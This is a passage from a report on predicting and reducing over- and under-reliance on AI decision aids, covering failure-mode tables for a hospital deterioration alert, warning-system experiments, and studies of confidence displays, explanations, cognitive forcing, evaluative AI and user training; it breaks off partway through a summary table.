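When a model writes free text, developers can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Neither number is calibrated by default. The model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its text, and agreement measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high score.

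A team should therefore treat any such number as a raw score. Experts first need to mark a sample of outputs as right or wrong, claim by claim if the output is a summary. The team can then recalibrate the score and check whether it separates true claims from false ones. An overall error rate can't separate them. In the cardiology trial, for example, the rate of invented statements showed how often to expect one, but not which responses to check.

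The calibration applies only to the model version, instructions and type of task that the team tested, so the team needs to repeat the test when any of them changes. Until it has tested the calibration for the current setup, the team should not show percentages and should link each claim to its source so that users can check it.

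## How do teams predict over-reliance and under-reliance before release?

Statistical tests show how often an analytic will be wrong, but the harm also depends on what users do when it is. A team can predict some of that behavior before release by going through the users' work one decision at a time and asking how each decision could go wrong with the analytic in use. The team records the answers in a table of reliance failures and uses it as a list of things to fix and test.

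### Building the table

The rows come from hierarchical task analysis, a human-factors method that breaks a goal into smaller tasks and specifies when people do each one. On a ward with an alert for deteriorating patients, a nurse decides whether to go to a patient now, whether to call a doctor, and whom to check next on her round. The lack of an alert may well influence whom she checks next, but a team can easily leave out that decision because most of the patients it concerns have no alert.

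For each decision, the team lists the wrong outputs that users would follow, the correct outputs they would disregard, and the cases where they would take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Such cases can occur even with an analytic that never raises alerts. A caseworker may think a family is safe because it is far down a ranked list, and an intelligence analyst may assume that a summary includes everything important.

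The columns come mostly from failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail, then record the cause and effect of each failure and the chance that somebody will notice it in time. A design team can do the same for people's responses to an analytic, and add a countermeasure and a test. Three rows for the ward alert might look like this.

| Decision and failure | Cause | Consequence | Chance of detection | Countermeasure | Test |
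|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calling a doctor:** nurse calls because of a false alert, without examining the patient | "High risk" sounds like a diagnosis, and she fears blame for overriding it | Needless tests, and a doctor kept from a sicker patient | High: the doctor examines the patient | Ask for the nurse's own findings before the call | Mock shift with false alerts: count calls made without an examination |
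| **Going to the patient:** nurse puts off answering a true alert | About seven in ten alerts are false, and true ones look the same | Treatment starts late | Moderate: another nurse may notice at the next routine check | Show what triggered the alert, and pass unanswered alerts to a colleague | Mock shift with a realistic share of false alerts: time the response to true ones |
| **Planning the round:** nurse postpones checking a patient who has no alert | The screen looks the same for a low score and a missing score | A patient deteriorates unseen | Low: nothing prompts anybody to look | Mark patients without a score, and keep routine checks for everyone | Mock shift with a deteriorating patient who has no alert: see who checks, and when |

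*Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, considers software that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft deviates from its expected path. If the software gives too many false alerts, a controller might ignore an accurate one. She might also miss a deviation when no alert sounds, or fail to check whether an alert is valid.

Nurses and doctors should fill in the decisions, the consequences and the chance of detection, because they know who else sees the patient and when. Statisticians supply the causes that come from the tool, such as how often it gives false alerts and which patients it tends to miss. Human-factors researchers explain why a user would respond as predicted and propose countermeasures. All of them should agree on the tests. Developers who complete the table alone will be tempted to write "inattention" as the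 cause and "training" as the countermeasure, which would not reduce false alerts.

#### Deciding which failures matter most

Engineers often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. The resulting score can mislead, because a fatal failure rated 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, the same as a nuisance rated 2, 10 and 3.

Where a team has data, it can estimate the number of patients instead. Of 1,000 patients on the ward, 40 get a true alert and 10 deteriorate without one. If nurses put off one true alert in ten, and somebody else notices half of those patients in time, 2 patients are missed. If nurses also postpone checking half of the 10 patients without an alert, and somebody notices one in five of those in time, another 4 are missed. Postponing checks when there is no alert would therefore be the more serious problem.

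The probabilities in this calculation are guesses, so the team should test how changing them affects the result. If nurses put off three true alerts in ten, 6 patients go unnoticed instead of 2, and the order reverses. The team should therefore measure how nurses respond to true alerts before spending much money on countermeasures.

#### Finding failures that nobody listed

Designers tend to list the failures they have already thought about. The premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, encourages people to look for others. The team imagines that the project has failed, and everyone writes down reasons why. For the ward alert, the facilitator might say that a patient has died despite a correct alert, or that nurses have muted the tool after a month.

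Participants should write down their reasons alone before anyone speaks, so that a junior nurse doesn't have to start by contradicting the consultant who wanted the tool. The team then adds each plausible reason as a new row. Participants can only give reasons they can imagine, so the team should invite people who work nights and weekends, when fewer colleagues are around to notice a mistake.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

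To fill in the causes, a team can draw on decades of experiments with warning systems. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. One is acting on an alert, and the other is resting on silence, which means taking no precautions while no alert sounds. (Meyer's own terms are "compliance" and "reliance", but reliance in its broader sense covers both.)

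Ideally, users would act on alerts according to how often alerts are right, and trust the absence of an alert according to how often it correctly means that all is well. False alarms would then reduce only users' willingness to act on alerts, and misses would reduce only their trust when there is no alert. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are this separate.

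Researchers gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 thirty-second trials. One group had no help, and another had an aid that announced every failure correctly. Two groups had aids that were right only 60 per cent of the time. One gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

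| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time to failures with an alert | 0.91 s (no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alerts acted on | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alerts acted on | – | – | 35% | – |
| Correct silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Missed failures accepted as normal | – | – | – | 5% |
| Ability to tell failures from normal trials (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

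The last row shows d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell real failures from normal readings. Students with the false-alarm aid scored lower than students with no aid.

They still acted on 93 per cent of true alerts but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. So the second row of the ward table should predict delayed responses at least as much as ignored alerts.

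Misses did not slow responses to alerts, but they made students accept fewer correct silences and watch the gauge more, which took attention away from the joystick task. False alarms had this effect too. Students whose aid gave false alarms but had no misses did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easy to notice and may lower people's general trust in an aid. A team that lowers an alert's threshold to catch more patients should therefore not assume that nurses will feel safer when no alert sounds.

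Earlier research suggested the same pattern. In a study of simulated drone flight by Dixon and Wickens, false alarms appeared to affect both responses and misses appeared to affect only one, but the statistical evidence was weak. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during a similar task. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

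However, false alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots acted on alerts less as false alerts became more common, but did better at their other task. The study concluded that systems prone to misses hurt performance. People may also keep obeying bad warnings. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a visual detection task resembling production control. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment. So a high rate of false alarms is a reason to predict under-reliance, but the team still needs the row on over-reliance.

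#### From students to nurses

The laboratory numbers don't transfer directly to a ward. In the false-alarm group, 40 of 72 alerts (56 per cent) were right, compared with about 30 per cent on the ward. A student could check an alert by looking at a gauge on the same screen, but a nurse may have to leave one patient to examine another. Both differences suggest that nurses would delay longer than students did, though professional duty and the risk to a patient could make them respond faster.

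The results for silence are even harder to apply to the ward. Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but 32 of that aid's 72 silences were wrong, and the students knew to expect this. On the ward, 10 of 865 silences are wrong, or about one in 87, so nurses will rarely see a miss and have little reason to keep looking for one.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to this situation. The experiment examined how people responded when a decision aid failed for the first time after working correctly many times. It treated wrong advice, which it linked to automation bias, as a separate failure from missing advice, which it linked to complacency. A team should also treat them separately, because a countermeasure against one may not help with the other. For example, if the software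 asks a nurse for her findings only when an alert fires, it won't prompt her to examine a patient who has no alert.

### From interviews to written requirements

In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) found that people who buy and build military systems were generally unfamiliar with this research and had no systematic process for applying it. The team, mostly from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, summarised 39 papers and sorted the advice into ten themes, including calibrated trust.

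The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turned the themes into an interview procedure. An interviewer describes the planned system to an expert, asks about her hardest tasks and the automation she already uses, and then spends about an hour on prepared questions. The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role. The table paraphrases some of its questions and requirements.

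| Theme | Interview question | Related requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | In which conditions does your system usually give unreliable information? | Show when users can rely on the system, when they need to supervise it more closely, and when its performance is unacceptable |
| Observability (seeing what the system is doing) | When were you confused about what your system was doing? | Explain errors, so that users don't abandon the system |
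| Directing attention | When did you miss something important because it didn't stand out? | Alert users early enough for them to intervene |
| Directability (being able to redirect the system) | When the situation changes, what would you need to know to direct the system's response? | Let users override the system and take control |

After the interviews, the team sorts the answers by theme. It can start from a general requirement and add details from the interviews, or turn what people said into a "user story" that states who wants something, what they want and why. In interviews about an Army planning tool, for example, someone said that the system should show its confidence in its recommendations. This became a user story in which a planner wants confidence levels, the data behind them and an explanation of how the system calculated them.

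McDermott and colleagues classified that story under preventing under- and over-reliance. But the Facewise experiment showed that a system with a confidence score can get better ratings without clearly improving decisions. A team should therefore trace each requirement to a row in the failure table and test whether meeting the requirement reduces that failure.

General requirements also need enough detail for someone to test them. The guide gives the example of a targeting system that shows users it is 99 per cent accurate over land but misses 22 per cent of targets over water. For the ward alert, the team could require the screen to mark every patient who has no score because a test result is missing. A tester can check this in minutes, and the requirement addresses a specific cause in the third row.

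McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements may contradict one another, since not all of them apply to any one system. One requirement is that the system raise few false alarms, but the guide gives no way to weigh these against misses, so clinicians and statisticians still have to choose the threshold.

A report on work done for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, from 2019 to 2020 found that the agency had a few standards for alarms in air traffic systems but no human-factors handbook on integrating those alarms. The report called for a standard method of deciding when and how to use alarms, partly to reduce their number.

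*Trust at every step* (Antweiler and Fuchs, 2025) proposed "trust quality gates" for teams that build clinical decision tools. The team sets criteria, such as data quality, accuracy and ease of use, before development starts and checks them during implementation. This helps because clinicians and data scientists have to agree on standards before they have a product to defend. But the gates are mainly meant to build trust, so a tool could pass them even if its users trusted it too much. For the ward alert, the team could add a limit on how many deteriorating patients nurses may miss in a rehearsal when the alert fails to go off.

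### Walkthroughs and rehearsals

A team can start checking its table before it has a working model. In a walkthrough, team members and a few users use sketches to go through a case one screen at a time. At each step, they ask what the nurse would notice, what she would think it meant and what she would do next. A walkthrough takes an afternoon and is good at finding misleading words and symbols, but it may miss problems that appear when the nurse is busy, because the participants have nothing else competing for their attention.

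A rehearsal adds competition for nurses' attention. Nurses work through part of a simulated shift with invented patients while a researcher sends mock alerts to their screens. Telephones ring, relatives ask questions, and two patients need help at once. The mock alerts should be false about as often as real ones will be, because nurses would respond more readily if nearly every alert were true. Some patients should deteriorate without an alert, and at least one should have no score. Afterwards, the researcher asks each nurse what she thought the absence of an alert meant.

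Testing a prototype can uncover such failures. In July 2017, MITRE researchers took part in an evaluation of Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed the problem. The software also started some manoeuvres itself without explaining why, so operators had to investigate. McDermott and colleagues found that interviews worked better than a questionnaire because written answers became shorter and less useful towards the end.

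Small rehearsals help teams discover failures but give poor estimates of how common they are. If none of six nurses makes a particular mistake, up to 39 per cent of nurses might still make it, at 95 per cent confidence. To measure the rate, teams need a larger, formal test with planted errors.

### Comparing predictions with real use

Even a careful rehearsal can fail to reproduce real workplace conditions. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a well-known example in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses at clinics in Thailand photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a Google system checked the photos for signs of diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness.

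The developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs, a sensible precaution because a patient wrongly given the all-clear could lose their sight. But many clinics couldn't darken the room properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images in the first six months. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting for results.

Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes far away. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because the patients might travel for nothing. A log would record this as low use, and a manager might conclude that the nurses distrusted the model. The nurses were worried about what would happen to the patient next, so better accuracy figures would not have helped. The team could have included this problem in a failure table if somebody had followed a rejected photograph through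 to the patient's next appointment. A trial in the actual rooms would have revealed the problem with the light.

Air traffic control lets teams compare laboratory predictions with live work, because its alerts are often false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at American centres that handle aircraft between airports. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

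At five American air traffic control facilities, higher rates of false conflict alerts did not go with more ignored or delayed responses, although the laboratory results would lead a team to expect controllers to respond slowly or not at all. Controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, but many of those alerts were very brief, and a controller who does nothing about a false alert has made no mistake. Controllers also watch the traffic themselves and may see a conflict before the alert sounds. A nurse can't watch all her patients at once, so false alarms might affect her more, but this prediction still has to be tested on a ward.

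Researchers have studied over-reliance and under-reliance more than they have tested the methods for predicting them. McDermott and colleagues tried their evaluation on a prototype but did not compare the errors it predicted with those users later made. Dixon and colleagues stated their predictions in advance and found support for most of them, but they predicted average differences between groups of students, which is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong on a particular ward.

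A team can test its own predictions of over-reliance and under-reliance by writing each one so that later observations could contradict it. For example, it could replace "Nurses may ignore alerts", which fits almost any result, with "Nurses will reach nine in ten patients with a true alert within ten minutes". The team should date the table of predictions and keep the original version. If staff record 20 reliance failures in the first six months and only 8 were in the table, the team failed to predict 12 and can look for what they had in common before it builds its next tool.

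## Which displays, workflows and training improve reliance?

Once a team has predicted how people will misuse an analytic, it can change what the screen shows, change the order in which people work, or teach them more about the tool. Researchers have tested many of these measures, mostly on people recruited online for tasks that need no professional training, such as solving mazes or guessing incomes. These experiments show how people tend to respond to a design, but several results depend on what users can add to the tool's answer. Those results may differ for nurses and forecasters, who know things the participants did not.

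### Showing the tool's confidence

A confidence score is meant to show users when to follow the tool and when to use their own judgement. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use it this way. They asked 72 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, spread evenly over five levels of model confidence. For each, they made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

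When participants could not see the model's confidence, they chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. When they could see it, they chose the prediction much more often at confidence levels above 80 per cent. This was true even when they had to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction. So the display improved trust calibration, as measured by behaviour.

The display did not make final decisions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65 per cent of the time, and the model was right 75 per cent of the time. When the model was confident, most participants already agreed with it, so the display changed few answers. When it was unsure, the case was usually hard for people too, and their own predictions were no better than the model's.

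A team should find out how well users do on a tool's low-confidence cases before expecting a confidence display to improve decisions. Suppose the tool is right in 45 of 50 high-confidence cases and 30 of 50 low-confidence ones. A user who always follows it gets 75 cases right. If she decides the low-confidence cases herself and gets 25 right, her total falls to 70. If she knows something the tool doesn't and gets 40 of them right, her total rises to 85. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage by withholding marital status from the model, but this lowered the model's accuracy on test data by only about one percentage point.

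Confidence scores can also mislead people who compare different tools. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in live tournaments. Each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of systems that different people had built. On bonus questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. In one example, one AI gave a wrong answer with 93 per cent confidence, while the other gave the right answer with 87 per cent confidence.

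When people and AI disagreed, picking an answer by the AI's stated confidence worked about as well as chance. Teams rarely cited confidence scores as their reason for a decision, and when they did, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent when they cited their own knowledge. A hospital that puts scores from several tools on one screen should therefore first check that a score of 90 per cent means the same thing for each tool.

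### Confidence in words

Language models often convey confidence through wording instead of a number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people interpret that wording. Across the main experiments, 301 Americans read language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

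Researchers used a measure called AUC to compare how well the models' internal confidence and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations conveyed little of the models' internal information about their errors.

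In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer or its explanation was longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of confidence).

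The researchers then simulated a better display by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and on the questions where they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent.

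Recognising a doubtful answer is useful only if the user can then get better information. Clinicians often can, but the participants in this study could not. The study's models are also now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. A team building a tool that summarises patients' notes could still start with short text that states any doubt first, base the wording on a tested confidence score, and check how nurses interpret it.

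### When do explanations help?

An explanation is meant to expose faulty reasoning so the user can reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on tasks where people and AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews consisted of highlighted phrases. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

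People who saw the AI's recommendations with only confidence scores classified 89 per cent of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people without the AI. Those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's recommendation got 88 per cent right. These explanations made people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. People therefore became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left only a small difference overall.

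The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent. People followed the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve. Highlights chosen by a researcher instead of the AI made no significant difference either.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that revealed information in stages. Seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time before the explanation and 48.8 per cent after it.

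#### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will just accept the answer. The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and its explanation highlighted the route to the exit it named. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

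In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route did not clearly reduce over-reliance in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but it did in 50-by-50 mazes, which take much more effort to solve alone. In a second study, the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People given this list over-relied more than those shown the highlighted route, and about as much as those given no explanation.

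A third study made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. In a fourth study, people over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. They evidently put more effort into checking when the answer mattered more to them.

The maze and review results are consistent if an explanation must meet two conditions to improve reliance. Checking it must take much less effort than doing the task, as Vasconcelos and colleagues propose, and a wrong answer must produce a visible fault in the explanation. A highlighted route through a wall meets both conditions in a large maze. Highlights in a short review save little reading, and a negative review can contain a positive sentence, so highlighting it can support a wrong answer without a visible fault. For the law questions, one of the researchers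 had written a plausible argument for every wrong answer.

Explanations in professional tools will rarely have faults as clear as a route through a wall. Software can't mark where a diagnosis went wrong if it hasn't detected that the diagnosis is wrong. But it can check some facts, such as whether a test result quoted in a summary appears in the patient's record.

The quiz tournaments are a partial test of the hypothesis that explanations help when they are easy to check, because some AI explanations cited specific clues from the question, which players could check quickly. When explanations did this, teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. This fits the hypothesis, but it concerns under-reliance, whereas the maze studies measured over-reliance. A fuller test would also count how often such explanations led teams to abandon right answers. Gor and colleagues also did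 not assign explanations at random, so the AIs may have cited clues more often on questions that were easy for them.

The researchers also compared which features of an explanation predicted that the AI's answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning was a good sign that the AI was right, but players' choices depended more on quotations and similarity to the question's wording. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. A tool that quotes often might therefore persuade people of wrong answers, so a team should check that the quoted passages support the conclusion.

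### A test on physicians

*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) tested three interfaces on 47 critical-care physicians from five Israeli hospitals. Each physician considered three patients using a simulated system that predicted bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). One interface listed the ten measurements that mattered most to the algorithm. Another listed measurements that physicians commonly use, with the normal range for each. The third showed the same measurements as the second, but physicians first had to type in the patient's values.

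How often physicians agreed with the system did not differ between the interfaces. In the questionnaire, however, they reported less trust when they saw the algorithm's own features, though the result was borderline (p = 0.05). Physicians who rated the information as more relevant also trusted the system more, but relevance may not have caused the trust, because a physician who likes a tool may rate everything about it more highly.

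The physicians' decisions provide no evidence for or against showing familiar measurements to raise trust, although a team that looked only at the questionnaire would do so. Every prediction in the experiment was correct, so disagreeing was always under-reliance, and the experiment couldn't test whether a display that raised trust would also make physicians over-rely by accepting wrong predictions. With 15 or 16 physicians per interface and three decisions each, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference in agreement.

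### Making users think first

Katzburg and colleagues asked all their physicians to read the case before requesting a prediction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such steps reduce over-reliance. They call them cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick decision and make people think about it.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how well participants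 identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people who used these designs were still much less accurate when the AI was wrong than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. When the researchers counted the replacement as well as the ingredient, the reduction in over-reliance was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

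Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions, so the averages imply that, when it was right, people were correct about 72 per cent of the time with immediate suggestions and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about one case in five.

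This threshold is rough, because the 5-point loss could be due to chance. It also applies only if all errors are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one, forcing could be worthwhile even with a far more accurate tool.

#### Friction and lost time

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A team that picks the most popular design might therefore make users more likely to follow bad advice.

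People who enjoy demanding mental work may benefit more from forcing than others do. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient.

A delay is hard to justify in urgent work. The ward alert described earlier fires 135 times per 1,000 patients at the 5 per cent base rate, so a 30-second delay each time would add up to more than an hour and slow the response to every true alert. Showing output only on request takes less time, but a nurse who doesn't ask will miss any true warning.

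Asking users to judge before they see the AI's answer takes some time, and it can fail when people become attached to their first judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42 per cent lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. Keeping a confident first answer is useful only if people are more often right when they feel confident.

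A second AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as a quiz team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent overall.

The order of work may also matter when people search images. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, describes research in which a computer marked possible targets on a display. People missed fewer targets when they searched the display themselves before seeing the marks. The task was relevant to medical images, but a hospital would still need to measure how much longer each reading takes.

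#### Letting users turn the tool off

Quiz teams could also mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering certain questions without their approval. Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored with different muting decisions. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight got 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

But their timing was poor. Teams muted the AI too late in 73 per cent of cases, after it had already given wrong answers, and too early in 18 per cent. When they muted it too early, they were nearly ten questions early on average, in games of 20. Gor and colleagues recommend controls for particular topics or levels of difficulty instead of one switch for everything. For example, a forecaster could turn off hail probabilities for the area around a failed radar and keep them elsewhere.

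### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Most of the designs so far give an answer and then try to make users question it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. With "evaluative AI", users consider possible answers and the tool provides evidence for and against each. Users have to weigh the evidence themselves because they have no suggested answer to accept.

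Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. It compares how likely a finding would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis) ÷ P(finding | not hypothesis)]

Suppose confusion occurs in 40 per cent of patients with a serious infection and 10 per cent of patients without one. Its weight is log₂(40/10), or +2, so it counts for infection. If a normal white blood cell count occurs in 30 per cent of infected patients and 60 per cent of the others, its weight is log₂(30/60), or −1, so it counts against infection. If the two findings are independent within each group, their weights add up to +1, so together they double the odds of infection.

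In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people who used this design made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. These results are more promising than those for cognitive forcing because accuracy also improved, but the design still needs testing with professionals who have little time.

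The design can also work with images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. A dermatologist who suspects one diagnosis could check the evidence against it before deciding.

Weighing evidence takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It suggests evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions where users have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when people make decisions at scale. So evaluative AI probably suits an intelligence analyst with several days to investigate a plot better than a nurse answering dozens of alerts. It could fail if users look only at evidence for the answer they already favour, or if the right answer isn't among the options.

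### Training and documentation

Users can also learn about an analytic before they work with it. In *"Hello AI"*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) asked 21 pathologists what they would want to know about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. They wanted to know its strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do well, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to grade tumours more severely than they would.

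Sendak and colleagues (2020) designed a one-page "Model Facts" label to give clinicians some of this information. It describes what a model predicts, how well it performed and in which patients, how to use it, and when not to. Their paper doesn't test whether the label changes clinicians' decisions.

An experiment described earlier suggests that such labels have limits. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, yet participants were right only 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing its answers. If the AI was about that accurate during the experiment, they would have done much better by always following it. There was no comparison group that didn't know the figure, so the result can't show whether knowing it helped.

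An overall accuracy figure doesn't show where a tool is weak, so a label's warnings are probably its most useful part, provided users can recognise the situations they describe. A nurse learns more from "less reliable for patients on beta blockers" than from a general statement that the model has limitations.

#### Practice with feedback

Ordinary practice may not be enough to teach users to recognise those situations. In the income experiment, participants saw the right answers for 20 practice cases and received feedback on the next 40. Those without confidence scores still followed the model about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high.

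Quiz teams improved with experience. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one in 27 per cent of cases at first and 75 per cent by the end. Wrong final answers on bonus questions fell from 28 to 18 per cent. However, the topics changed between rounds and every team had AI teammates, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Players also learned the right answer immediately, while a forecaster or caseworker may wait a long time for an outcome or never learn it.

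A team can speed up feedback by training users on past cases with known outcomes. Suppose the ward alert often underestimates the risk for patients on beta blockers, which slow the heart and so can hide a warning sign. In training, nurses would judge several of these patients, see the score, and then learn the outcome. They would also practise on patients for whom the score was right.

Training should include both successes and failures. According to research that Marusich and colleagues summarise, people's trust changes more after a failure than after a success, so training on failures alone could teach nurses to reject good alerts. Training on successes alone could make them complacent. The team should also tell nurses how common each failure is in live work, since failures will be more common in training.

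This method would give users more specific knowledge than the general AI course that failed to protect physicians from flawed ChatGPT advice. Researchers still need to compare how practice on known failures and other kinds of training affect later decisions. A team could also add reminders during live work. Marusich and colleagues report that people's trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability, and that cues can help when people show signs of trusting it too much or too little.

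The table can help a team choose a countermeasure for a failure it has predicted.

| Intervention | Error it targets | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Zhang and colleagues: people followed the model more when it was confident, but accuracy did not rise | Calibrating scores and making them comparable |
| Confidence in words | Over-reliance | Steyvers and colleagues: matching words to confidence improved people's estimates but not their answers | Linking the wording to a tested score |
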